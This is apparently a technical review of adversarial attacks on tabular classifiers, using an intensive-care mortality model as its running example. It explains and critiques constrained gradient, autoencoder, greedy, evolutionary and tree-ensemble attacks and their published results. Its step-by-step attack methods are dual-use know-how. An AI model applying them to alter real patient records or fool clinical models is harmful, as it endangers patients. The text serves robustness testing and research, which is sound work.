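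A mismatch between two values is easier to miss in a longer record. With 15 numeric columns, the cut-off rises to 5.00. The record with high haemoglobin and low haematocrit, at a distance of 3.16, now passes if its other 13 values are average. Even if those values add a typical amount to the squared distance, about 13, the total is about 23, which is still below the limit of 25.

The distance fails in a different way when one column is calculated exactly from others. If mean arterial pressure is always calculated from systolic and diastolic pressure, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse is a common workaround, but it gives no weight to a direction in which the data never vary. Breaking the formula therefore adds nothing to the distance, and exact formulas have to be checked separately.

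### Searching inside a learned model of the data

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each pair of columns with one linear relationship. Some researchers instead train a neural network to model ordinary records and use it to guide the attack. This suits cases where a statistical program rejects records that don't resemble the rest.

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, tried this on the task of predicting death from intensive-care data on about 91,000 patients. They define a valid adversarial example as one that leaves fixed columns unchanged and is sufficiently probable among patients with the same true outcome. That probability is difficult to estimate, so their implementation approximates it. One network turns each record into 20 numbers, called an embedding, and a single-neuron classifier predicts death from the embedding. Together they serve as a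 substitute for the model under attack.

1. Find the changeable column with the largest gradient and add it to the set of columns to alter.
2. Calculate changes to the columns in that set that push the prediction towards the wrong answer while keeping the new embedding close to the original one.
3. Return each value to the nearest value allowed in its column.
4. Repeat with one more column until the prediction flips.

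The attack fooled the substitute model on 94.4% of 500 patients, changing an average of 3.5 of the 126 columns. Most of the altered records differed from the originals in only one or two columns. The same records fooled three models built from decision trees only 20% to 27% of the time. When the attack chose columns by their importance to the target model, these rates rose to between 36% and 61%.

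These figures show that small sets of changes can cause a mortality model to make wrong predictions, but they don't establish that the altered records were coherent. Mathov and colleagues trained the embedding to place patients with the same outcome close together, so closeness reflects a similar prognosis as well as similar values. Step 3 checks each column separately, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the combination of values is possible. They also kept only one column from each group with correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95. The model therefore can't receive mismatched values from those columns, but anyone altering the hospital's own record would still have to keep them consistent.

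A newer attack searches within the space learned by a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the record from that code. Training arranges the codes so that nearby ones decode to similar records. Real data lie near a set of records that researchers call the data manifold, and an attack that tries to stay on it is called "on-manifold".

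He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, encode a record as a code z of 8 or 16 numbers, add a change δ to the code, decode the result and submit it to the target model. They then adjust δ to reduce

λ · max(score of the correct answer − highest other score, 0) + ‖δ‖²

and repeat this up to 300 times. The first term pushes the model towards an error, and the second keeps the new code close to the old one. For categories, the decoder picks the most probable value, so every category in the altered record is a real one.

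They tested the attack on six datasets, none of them clinical, and on three kinds of model. The table below gives results for an ordinary neural network on four of the datasets, with the fast gradient sign method for comparison. An outlier is an altered record whose latent code falls outside the typical region.

| Dataset (records) | Fast gradient sign: success, outliers | Autoencoder attack: success, outliers |
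|---|---|---|
| Census income (30,162) | 95.8%, 78.2% | 51.0%, 16.5% |
| Phishing websites (11,430) | 94.6%, 100% | 98.0%, 17.8% |
| Electricity prices (45,312) | 59.6%, 0% | 80.2%, 3.0% |
| German credit (1,000) | 98.7%, 78.0% | 9.4%, 0% |

On the phishing data, the autoencoder attack succeeded slightly more often than the simpler attack and produced far fewer outliers. On the electricity data, the simpler attack produced no outliers, so searching directly in the columns doesn't always lead to unusual records.

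The comparison favours the autoencoder attack in two ways. The fast gradient sign method always changes every numeric column by the maximum allowed, here half of the column's range, while the autoencoder attack searches for a small change. He, Stevens and colleagues also assessed whether records were outliers in the latent space of the same autoencoder that guided their attack.

The outlier test may be too lenient. As printed, it compares the Mahalanobis distance with a chi-square value that is meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent numbers, the printed rule flags a record only when its distance exceeds 26.3, but the correct limit is 5.13. If the code follows the printed formula, the true outlier rates are higher than reported. The paper's combined measure, the in-distribution success rate, is also flawed because it multiplies the success rate by the share of records that are not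 outliers, instead of counting the records that meet both conditions. If half the attacks succeed and half the records are outliers, the product is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%.

The German credit result matters most for hospitals with small datasets. With only 1,000 records to learn from, the autoencoder reconstructed 74% of the categorical values correctly. The table has 11 categorical columns, so encoding and decoding a record would change about three of them before any attack began. Projected gradient descent, which needs no autoencoder, did better on the paper's combined measure, scoring 70.4% against 9.4% for the autoencoder-based attack.

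Moving a record through the latent space also tends to change many columns at once. On the census data, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 columns. When He, Stevens and colleagues penalised the total size of the changes, the success rate fell from 51% to 29%, but the number of changed columns stayed almost the same.

### Coherence, rare patients and impossible averages

A learned model can also check records after an attack. Itzhakev and colleagues propose measuring coherence with anomaly detection, comparing each altered record with genuine records from the class that the attacked model now predicts. Suppose an attack changes a patient's predicted outcome from death to survival, and her creatinine is 4 mg/dL. That value may be common among all intensive-care patients but rare among survivors, so only a comparison with survivors would flag it. They also use regression models to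 recalculate dependent columns when an attack changes the values that determine them.

This test conflicts with Mathov and colleagues' definition, which compares the altered record with those of patients who share the original's true outcome. If the patient in the example would still die, her altered record should resemble those of other patients who died. But the more closely it resembles a survivor's record, the better it does on Itzhakev and colleagues' test, and the more reason we have to suspect that "survival" is now the correct prediction.

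Any test of typicality can flag real patients because they are rare. A 95% cut-off flags 5% of genuine records by design, which would be about 4,600 of the 91,713 intensive-care patients in the table described earlier. For example, a patient who has bled heavily might have a haemoglobin of 5.2 g/dL and a haematocrit of 16%. Both values are three standard deviations below the average and they agree with each other, but her distance from the average patient is 3.04, which is past the cut-off of 2.45 and almost as far out as the mismatched record at 3.16.

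A record can also be typical by this measure and still be impossible. If 30% of patients are on a ventilator, the average record has a value of 0.3 in the ventilation column, where only 0 and 1 are valid. Its Mahalanobis distance from the average is zero, so it counts as the most typical record possible. The autoencoder's decoder avoids this error by choosing one category, but the attack does not check, for example, that a patient's lowest heart rate is below her highest.

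Excluding unusual records is reasonable when the threat is an attacker who has to get past a program that screens for them. It is much harder to justify when a hospital wants to know whether its model is reliable. Very sick patients often have extreme values, so a test limited to typical records may leave out the people for whom an error matters most. Removing outliers during data preparation can have the same effect. Mathov and colleagues did this before training their models, so neither the models nor the attack learned from those records.

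Measuring distance from the patient's own record, as He and colleagues do with deviation, avoids part of the problem. If the anaemic patient's haemoglobin rises from 5.2 to 5.4 g/dL and her haematocrit from 16% to 16.6%, the Mahalanobis distance between the two records is only 0.10, although both are far from the average. A tester can therefore include her and still reject a change that breaks the link between the two values. The chi-square cut-off no longer applies to this distance, so the tester has to set the budget another way, such as from the known error of the laboratory's measurements.

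## Categories, whole numbers and models without gradients

A tester who has chosen a distance still needs a way to find a damaging record within it. The gradient attacks described earlier do this by taking small steps, but many clinical columns can't change by a small amount.

### What rounding does to a gradient step

In the earlier example, the fast gradient sign method moved the invented patient's ventilation flag from 0 to 0.1. Rounding the flag to the nearest permitted value returns it to 0. It rounds to 1 only if the attack raises it by more than 0.5. A budget of that size, applied to every column, would also let the attack add 8 years to her age, 10 mmHg to her systolic pressure and 0.5 mg/dL to her creatinine.

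The same problem affects two entries in her diagnosis, where pneumonia starts at 1 and sepsis at 0. If each entry can change by at most ε, pneumonia stays at or above 1 − ε and sepsis at or below ε. A program that repairs the encoding by keeping the largest entry will therefore restore pneumonia unless ε exceeds 0.5.

Seven of the record's fifteen inputs can only be 0 or 1, and rounding erases whatever a small-step attack gained from them. The altered record may fool the model before rounding but not after. A tester who skips the rounding instead counts successes on impossible records. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing detection, where an attack assigns the impossible value 0.5 to a yes/no column that records whether a web page uses a "mailto" link.

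Whole numbers cause less trouble when a column has many values, but it matters when the attack rounds them. Rounding the patient's altered age of 68.6 gives 69, which is 0.125 standard deviations from the original 67 and exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the program must use 68. If the attack instead takes ten steps of 0.01 and rounds after each, every step adds 0.16 years and rounding removes it, so her age never changes.

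### Five image attacks on eleven tables

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues measured what happens when testers apply image attacks to tables with few changes. They ran five attacks:

- the fast gradient sign method
- projected gradient descent
- the basic iterative method, which resembles projected gradient descent but starts from the original record instead of a random point
- DeepFool
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change by penalising its size.

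The targets were logistic regression and three neural networks, trained on eleven datasets. Eight of the datasets contain only numbers, including the only clinical one, which covers breast cancer. The other three mix numbers and categories: census income (Adult), criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and electricity prices.

For Adult and COMPAS, where one-hot entries greatly outnumber numerical columns, the paper's summary reports that every attack on neural networks except projected gradient descent changed 0% to 1% of categorical entries and 72% to 99% of numerical entries. The numerical range doesn't fit all four attacks. Elsewhere, the paper reports that DeepFool changed 40% to 74% of numerical entries and that the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 0% to 2% of all entries for most models.

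He and colleagues conclude that these attacks favour numerical columns. That is hard to reconcile with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, however small the gradient. More likely, the networks' software blocked the gradient at the categorical entries, for example by converting each one-hot group back into a category number. The results for logistic regression, which has no layers that block the gradient in this way, support this explanation, because the same method changed 40% to 52% of categorical entries there. Inspecting the networks' gradients would confirm it or rule it out.

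Projected gradient descent changed about 50% of categorical entries on all three mixed datasets. He et al. suggest that its projection step helps it handle one-hot encodings. But a valid change of category alters exactly two entries, which limits how many entries an attack can change without breaking the encoding.

| Dataset | Categorical columns | One-hot entries | Most entries that valid switches can change |
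|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | 99 | 16 (16%) |
| COMPAS | 8 | 50 | 16 (32%) |
| Electricity | 1 | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Changing 50% of the entries exceeds the limit on every dataset. On Adult, that is about 50 entries, at least 33 of which can't belong to a valid switch. Many of these records must therefore have contained impossible categories, and the paper describes no step that repairs them.

The random start probably explains the 50%. It adds positive or negative noise to every entry. If the program then clips the entries to the range from 0 to 1, a 0 that the noise lowered returns to 0 and a 1 that it raised returns to 1, so about half the entries stay changed, whatever the dataset. The basic iterative method also clips its changes but has no random start, and it did not change the categories when attacking the networks.

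Repairing the records might have undone these changes. The benchmark's standard budget for projected gradient descent is 0.3, which is too small to switch any category if the repair keeps the largest entry. Some runs seem to have used a larger budget. On Adult, the paper reports an average L2 distance of 4.42 for one network, but moving all 105 inputs by 0.3 gives a distance of only 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. The appendix lists a budget of 1 for that combination.

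On Adult, the three attacks with an L∞ budget produced outliers nearly 100% of the time, judged by a cut-off on the Mahalanobis distance. The rates were 14% to 34% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 20% to 46% for DeepFool. Invalid categories don't explain all the L∞ outliers, because two of those attacks hardly changed any categories when used against the networks. A budget of 0.3 lets an attack move every number by 30% of its range, which for ages from 18 to 90 is nearly 22 years. The rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack is low partly because the attack often left records almost unchanged and failed to change the model's answer.

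Search settings also affected the results. When the basic iterative method attacked one of the transformer networks on the breast cancer table, its success rate fell from about 35% to nearly 0% as the budget grew. As with the chest X-rays, a larger budget can't make a model more robust. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. They gave the Carlini–Wagner attack only ten optimisation steps at each setting of its penalty, so a longer search might have improved its results too.

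### Why not try every combination?

If gradient steps fail on discrete columns, a program could try every permitted combination of values. For the invented patient, ventilation has two values, diagnosis four and the lactate flag two, giving 16 combinations. Letting each blood pressure reading vary by up to 10 mmHg in either direction raises the count to 7,056. The count reaches 11.4 million if haemoglobin can also vary by up to 1.0 g/dL, creatinine by up to 0.5 mg/dL and haematocrit by up to 3 percentage points, all at the precision shown in her record.

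The intensive-care table described earlier has 186 features. If each had only five possible values, there would be 5¹⁸⁶ records, or about 10¹³⁰. Limiting the number of altered columns helps, but only up to a point. With at most k altered columns and four alternatives for each, the count is

C(186, 1) × 4 + C(186, 2) × 4² + … + C(186, k) × 4ᵏ

where C(186, k) is the number of ways to choose k columns from 186. For three columns, this comes to 68 million records, which a model making 10,000 predictions a second could score in about two hours. For five columns, it comes to 1.8 trillion records and almost six years, for one patient.

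### Greedy, graph and evolutionary search

A greedy search avoids most of these combinations by choosing one change at a time.

1. List every permitted change to a single column, such as pneumonia to sepsis.
2. Submit each altered record to the model and note the new score.
3. Keep the change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong answer, or furthest per unit of cost.
4. Repeat from the new record until the model's answer flips or the budget runs out.

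With 186 columns and four alternatives for each, one round takes 744 predictions, and five rounds take at most 3,720. Every record the program tries has permitted values in each column, so it never has to round off a value. It also needs only the model's score, so it works on any kind of model.

Kireev and colleagues search for adversarial examples in a graph. Each node is a possible record, and each edge joins two records that differ in one column. The length of the edge is the cost of that change. The method first has to reduce each continuous column to a grid of values. A coarse grid speeds up the search but may miss lower-cost adversarial examples between its points.

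The program keeps a queue of promising records and always explores the best one next. If the queue holds only one record, this is greedy search. A queue of 10 or 100 gives beam search, which keeps other records to explore in case the best first change doesn't lead to an adversarial example. If the queue has no limit and records are ranked only by cost, the search is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost adversarial example on the grid, but it may have to explore a vast number of records.

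On the card-payment data, quesizes of 1, 10 and 100 gave the same success rates to the nearest percentage point. Greedy search also had a higher success rate and lower costs than a version of projected gradient descent adapted to categories. The ratio of a greedy example's cost to the minimum possible cost had a median of 1 and a mean of 1.80. A few examples cost over 100 times the minimum, so a greedy search can badly overstate how robust a model is for individual records. The attacker could change only three features of each payment, so the search had fewer ways to miss the cheapest example than it would with a patient's record.

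Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, compared search methods on a card-fraud model built from decision trees. Greedy search beat 500 random attempts at nearly every budget. Another method needs less computation because it visits the columns in random order and settles each one before moving to the next. It beat random search only at the largest budget, since settling one column before looking at the others can use up the budget on a poor choice.

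Melo and colleagues also changed some columns as a group. To simulate a thief switching cards, their program replaced all of a card's details with those of another card in the data. A clinical attack could likewise copy another patient's diagnosis and the columns that depend on it.

Evolutionary search keeps many altered copies of a record and improves them together. The program scores each copy, discards the worst, and makes new copies by taking some columns from one survivor and the rest from another. It then randomly changes, or mutates, a few columns and repeats the cycle. Changing a diagnosis is one possible mutation. The search can also combine two changes that achieve little separately, a combination that a greedy search might never try.

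Simonetto and colleagues built such an attack, MoEvA2, which scores copies on the model's error, their distance from the original and the rules they break. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on TabNet networks, without giving any attack access to the rules they had mined, and it beat their own gradient-based method on two of three datasets. But it took much longer to run, because an evolutionary search needs many predictions for every record.

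### TabPGD: adding up gradients before switching

Ben-Tov and colleagues' method, TabPGD, keeps the speed of gradient attacks but changes how they treat categories. It keeps a running total of the gradient for each category and switches the record to the category with the largest total, rather than moving one-hot entries by small amounts.

1. Start from a random valid record within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current record.
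3. Move each continuous column by a small step scaled to its range, and round whole-number columns.
4. Add the gradient at each one-hot entry to that entry's total, then set the entry with the largest total to 1 and the others in its group to 0.
5. Clip the numbers to their permitted ranges and to the budget.
6. Stop if the model is wrong, or go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

The next table follows the diagnosis through three iterations, starting from pneumonia. The gradients are invented, and the running totals are in brackets.

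| Iteration | Sepsis | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Stroke | Diagnosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) | −0.2 (−0.2) | pneumonia |
| 2 | 0.4 (0.7) | −0.1 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.1 (−0.1) | sepsis |
| 3 | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.4) | 0.0 (−0.1) | sepsis |

In the third iteration, pneumonia has the largest gradient, but sepsis still has the largest total. Without the totals, the diagnosis would switch back to pneumonia, and the attack might alternate between the two without making progress.

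The gradient is only a guide, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while switching categories moves the record a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. A network's output can change nonlinearly over that distance, so the category chosen using the gradient may be a poor one. Greedy search avoids this problem by running the model on each switched record, which requires one prediction per alternative.

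TabPGD's rounding rule may also prevent its steps from changing whole-number values such as age. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe rounding to the nearest whole number at every step, with each step covering 1/3,000 of the column's range. For ages from 18 to 90, a step is 0.024 years, which rounding would always cancel. Unless the program stores the unrounded value or rounds differently, age can change only at the random start.

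Ben-Tov and colleagues let their attack change each number by at most 1/30 of its range, but this limit did not apply to categories. For creatinine running from 0.3 to 15.3 mg/dL, the limit would be 0.5 mg/dL, while changing a diagnosis from pneumonia to stroke would not count against it. An extension of the attack cut the number of altered columns by up to half by repeatedly freezing the column that contributed least and running the attack again. All three of their datasets were non-clinical, covering phishing, bank marketing and census income.

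### Decision trees have no slope to follow

TabPGD still needs a gradient, and many clinical models don't have a useful one. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are common for clinical tables, combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether creatinine is above a threshold, leading to an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up these numbers and compares the total with a cut-off.

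Here is an invented model with three very small trees, which predicts death if the total is above zero.

| Question | If yes | If no | Patient's value | Nearest value with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine above 1.45 mg/dL? | +0.6 | −0.5 | 1.4 (no) | 1.5, or 0.10 standard deviations away |
| Systolic pressure below 113.5 mmHg? | +0.5 | −0.4 | 118 (no) | 113, or 0.25 standard deviations away |
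| Haemoglobin below 10.05 g/dL? | +0.4 | −0.3 | 10.2 (no) | 10.0, or 0.10 standard deviations away |

The patient's total is −0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −1.2, so the model predicts survival. A rise in creatinine from 1.40 to 1.44 leaves the total at −1.2, as does any other change that crosses no threshold. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the total jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. With a zero gradient, the fast gradient sign method leaves the record unchanged. Estimating the gradient from very small changes to the inputs fails for the same reason.

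The model is still fragile. Raising creatinine to 1.5 and lowering haemoglobin to 10.0 brings the total to 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 = +0.6, which changes the prediction to death. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found similar fragility in tree ensembles that classify handwritten digits. These models also lack a gradient, and despite competitive accuracy they were consistently easier to fool than the other models tested, including a neural network.

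Greedy search solves the invented example because raising creatinine alone lifts the total from −1.2 to −0.1, but it can fail on deeper trees. Suppose a tree tests haemoglobin only after creatinine has passed 1.45, and its output changes only when the results of both tests change. Changing either value alone then has no effect, so a search that tests one column at a time has no basis for choosing either.

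### Searching among the leaves

An attacker who can see the trees can avoid these flat regions by searching over combinations of leaves. Records that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same total, so the search needs to consider only the record nearest the original for each combination.

Kantchelian and colleagues express this as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For the three small trees, let a, b and c equal 1 if the attack changes the answer about creatinine, systolic pressure or haemoglobin, and 0 otherwise. Changing an answer adds the difference between the two leaves to the total, so the program has to

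minimise 0.10a + 0.25b + 0.10c, subject to 1.1a + 0.9b + 0.7c > 1.2

The first line adds up the changes, measured in standard deviations, and the second requires the total to rise above zero. No single change is enough. The solution with the smallest total change is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, at 0.20 standard deviations.

Larger trees need more variables, plus further conditions that make exactly one leaf active in each tree and keep the answers at different splits consistent. For example, creatinine can't be both above 2.0 and below 1.45. The solver accepts other linear conditions, so a tester can also require the four diagnosis entries to add up to 1. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the solver can minimise any linear objective.

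An exact solution can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input that gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They translated a well-known logic puzzle into trees. The puzzle is to decide whether any true-or-false settings satisfy every clause in a list. In a puzzle with 13 clauses, each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 if the clause holds and −13 if it doesn't. One failed clause makes the total at most 12 − 13 = −1, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. A fast attack that worked on every tree ensemble would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

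*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that gives up exactness for speed. It starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original. At each step, it looks for a nearby combination of leaves that differs in one tree, still produces a wrong prediction and lies closer to the original. Changing one leaf can alter several columns at once, which helps the search get past the flat regions.

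They compared it with the exact method and three black-box attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier with 200 trees for each of its ten classes. Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, follow the boundary between classes using only the model's predicted classes. The third, Cube, makes random changes at the edge of the L∞ budget.

| Attack | Largest single change, relative to the smallest possible | Seconds per image |
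|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf search | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

A tester who used only Sign-OPT would overestimate the size of the changes needed to fool this model by a factor of about 14. Black-box search works on tree models, but its failure to find an adversarial example is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

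Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the search that changes one column at a time. On the digits, its average L2 change was 0.229, against 0.108 for the leaf search. On a physics table with 28 numerical columns, the gap was much smaller, at 0.011 against 0.009. One table can't show whether single-column search would do as well on patient records, which also contain categories.

An attacker without access to the trees can also use a substitute neural network, as Mathov and colleagues did with intensive-care data. Their low success rates against trees may reflect the differences between the two models more than the robustness of the trees.

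When exact methods finish, they give a clearer answer than any of these searches. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that they return an adversarial example, prove that none exists within the budget, or run out of time.

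## Rules that tie columns together, and attacks that obey them

Most of the searches described so far give every column a permitted value, but the values can still be inconsistent with one another. If the invented patient's systolic pressure rises from 118 to 130 mmHg, her mean arterial pressure must rise from 82 to (130 + 2 × 64) / 3 = 86 mmHg, so an attack that changes only the systolic pressure produces an invalid record.

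*Constrained Adaptive Attack* sorts the constraints on a record into four kinds:

- Immutability fixes the columns that an attacker can't change, such as age or a past diagnosis.
- Boundaries set the lowest and highest permitted values, such as 0.3 and 15.3 mg/dL for creatinine.
- Types state whether a column holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. Age is a whole number, and ventilation is yes or no.
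- Relations link two or more columns, as the formula for mean arterial pressure does. Another example is that a patient's lowest heart rate of the day can't exceed her highest.

The first two kinds depend on the purpose of the test. An outsider may be unable to change a patient's age, but a clerk can mistype it, so a test of accidental errors should let age vary. Testers often take boundaries from the data. For a credit dataset, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* used the extreme values in the training records. Doing the same with patient records would exclude any value outside the range seen in training.

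Few attacks handle all of these constraints. In their review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues group boundaries and types together as "structural" constraints, leaving three kinds. Of these studies, 38 enforced structural constraints, 33 kept some columns fixed and 28 dealt with relations between columns, but only 13 did all three. Among the 28 that dealt with relations, 19 applied explicit rules and 13 used indirect methods, usually a generative model trained on real records (some studies did both). Generative models are a weak safeguard. The review cites work in which up to 99% of generated records broke the constraints.

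None of the 53 studies was presented as medical. The review classes 24 as general-purpose, 19 as cybersecurity and five as finance. The other five covered areas such as connected devices and online advertising. Some of the general-purpose studies, including the intensive-care study by Mathov and colleagues, did use medical data.

### Changing the model's inputs or the measurements behind them

Hospital software often calculates some columns from others, so it matters where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who alters the data on its way to the model can change mean arterial pressure alone, but a simple check of the formula would catch the mismatch. If the attacker instead alters the blood pressure reading in the chart, the software recalculates mean arterial pressure, so the values still match.

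An attack on the measurements has to include this recalculation when it follows the gradient. In the invented table, one standard deviation of systolic pressure is 20 mmHg. Raising systolic pressure by that much raises the mean by 6.7 mmHg, or 0.56 of its own standard deviation. By the chain rule, the total effect of systolic pressure is therefore

g(systolic) + 0.56 × g(mean)

where each g is the gradient for one scaled column with the others held still. Suppose a risk score has a weight of −0.4 on systolic pressure and +0.9 on the mean. Judging by the first weight alone, raising systolic pressure lowers the predicted risk. With the mean recalculated, the combined effect is −0.4 + 0.56 × 0.9 = +0.1, so the predicted risk goes up. An attacker who ignored the formula would push the reading in the wrong direction.

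Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two attacks that handle dependent columns in this way. ConAML, designed for industrial control systems, sends the gradient back to the independent columns and then adjusts the dependent ones. FENCE groups related columns into families. When it changes the column with the largest gradient, it also updates the columns that depend on that column.

Derived columns can also restrict the direction of a change. Suppose the table records the day's highest heart rate, and the attacker can add readings but not delete them. A false reading can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. One dataset in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* covers network traffic from hijacked computers (botnets) and has a similar rule that the attacker can add connections but not remove them.

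### Turning rules into penalties

To handle relations automatically, a program needs them in a standard form. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses a small grammar, in which a vertical bar separates the alternatives:

ω := ω₁ and ω₂ | ω₁ or ω₂ | ψ₁ ⋈ ψ₂
ψ := c | fᵢ | xᵢ | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂

Here ω is a rule, ψ is a numerical expression, ⋈ is a comparison (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >), and ⊕ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. An expression can contain a constant c, the current value fᵢ of column i, or its original value xᵢ. The original value allows rules about change, such as f(highest heart rate) ≥ x(highest heart rate).

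Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, converts each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record meets the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The table below applies this to three clinical rules. The first and third examples extend the record that the fast gradient sign method produced in the first section by assuming that the attack also moved the filler value for lactate from 2.0 to 2.15.

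| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure = (systolic + 2 × diastolic) / 3 | Size of the difference between the two sides | 83.2 against 82 gives 1.2 |
| Lowest heart rate ≤ highest heart rate | max(0, lowest − highest) | 92 and 88 give 4 |
| Missing-lactate flag = 0, or lactate = 2.0 | The smaller of the two differences | Differences of 0.9 and 0.15 give 0.15 |

If a rule joins two conditions with "and", their penalties add up. CPGD then follows the gradient of

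model's error − sum of penalties

and returns the record to the perturbation budget after each step.

With this sum, an invalid record can score higher than a valid one if its extra error exceeds its penalty. A record with an error of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.3 scores 1.7, while a valid record with an error of 1.5 scores 1.5. The attack would choose the first record, even though an attacker who needs a valid record can't use it. Gradient steps also rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so mean arterial pressure might end up at 85.9 instead of 86.

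CPGD's step size is a further weakness. The published schedule is

ηₖ = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where k counts the steps from zero, K is their total number, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The tests in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* used ten steps and a budget of 0.5. Since ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, each step is a tenth of the one before it: 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on. If the program scales every gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, all ten steps together cover less than 0.056, about a ninth of the budget. CPGD's poor results in those tests may therefore owe more to this schedule than to the penalties.

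### Repairing the record and adapting the step

CAPGD, the adaptive version of CPGD, keeps the penalties but searches differently.

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a gradient step, which at first is twice as long as the budget, and return the record to the budget. Then combine this move, with a weight of 0.75, with the previous change, with a weight of 0.25.
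3. Repair the record. For every rule that sets a column equal to a formula, recalculate that column. If the blood pressure is now 130/64, mean arterial pressure becomes 86.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective. Also halve it if the best result hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
5. Keep the best record, and count it as a success only if it is within the budget, meets every constraint and fools the model.

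The repair handles only equations and can break other rules. If the table also lists 84 mmHg as the day's highest mean pressure, a repaired mean of 86 contradicts it. The repair can also push a record over the budget, and the next step then shrinks all the changes in proportion. Linear formulas still hold after this scaling. For example, if the attack halves a 12 mmHg rise in systolic pressure and the resulting 4 mmHg rise in the mean, the new values of 124 and 84 still agree. A nonlinear formula, such as the one for body mass index (weight divided by height squared), would no longer hold exactly.

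*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested each component of its attack by removing it. Removing the repairs after each step left the attack just as effective on intensive-care data, where all the relations are linear. On credit data, which also has nonlinear relations, it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. The repairs may simply have had little to correct in the intensive-care data, since they ignore inequalities such as "lowest ≤ highest". Removing the adaptive step had a larger effect on the intensive-care data, raising the same type of network's accuracy under attack from 10.2% to 42.3%.

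### Evolutionary search, and a combined attack

MOEVA, the evolutionary attack called MoEvA2 in the previous section, scores each altered copy of a record separately on the model's error, the size of the change and the total penalty, instead of adding the three together. One copy ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one.

If one copy fools the model but breaks the blood pressure formula, and another is valid but doesn't fool the model, neither is better on both counts. The search can therefore keep both, and combining their columns may produce a valid record that fools the model. In these tests, MOEVA ran for 100 rounds with 100 new copies per round, or about 10,000 predictions per record.

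Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), the method the paper is named after, runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. This saves time because CAPGD quickly handles the easy records. Against TabNet on the intensive-care data, CAPGD took 5 seconds, MOEVA 77 seconds and CAA 25 seconds. The graph search by Kireev and colleagues took almost three hours and succeeded on far fewer records.

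### Results for intensive-care deaths

The intensive-care data described earlier, in which 8.6% of the patients died, came from a 2020 competition run by Women in Data Science (WiDS). *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts 30 relations between its columns, while later papers count 31. The attacks altered only the records of patients whose deaths the model had predicted correctly. The aim was to make the model predict survival. If an attack produced an invalid record, the model's answer counted as correct.

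The table gives the accuracy of five neural networks on patients who died. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network weigh some columns more heavily than others. RLN and STG limit how much the network relies on each column, and VIME first learns from records without outcomes.

| Network | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
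| RLN | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 71.5% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% |
| STG | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

CPGD made TabNet miss fewer than 5% of the deaths it had predicted correctly, while CAA made it miss 93%. The network and the rules were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the search. (The figures from TabularBench in the first section differ slightly.)

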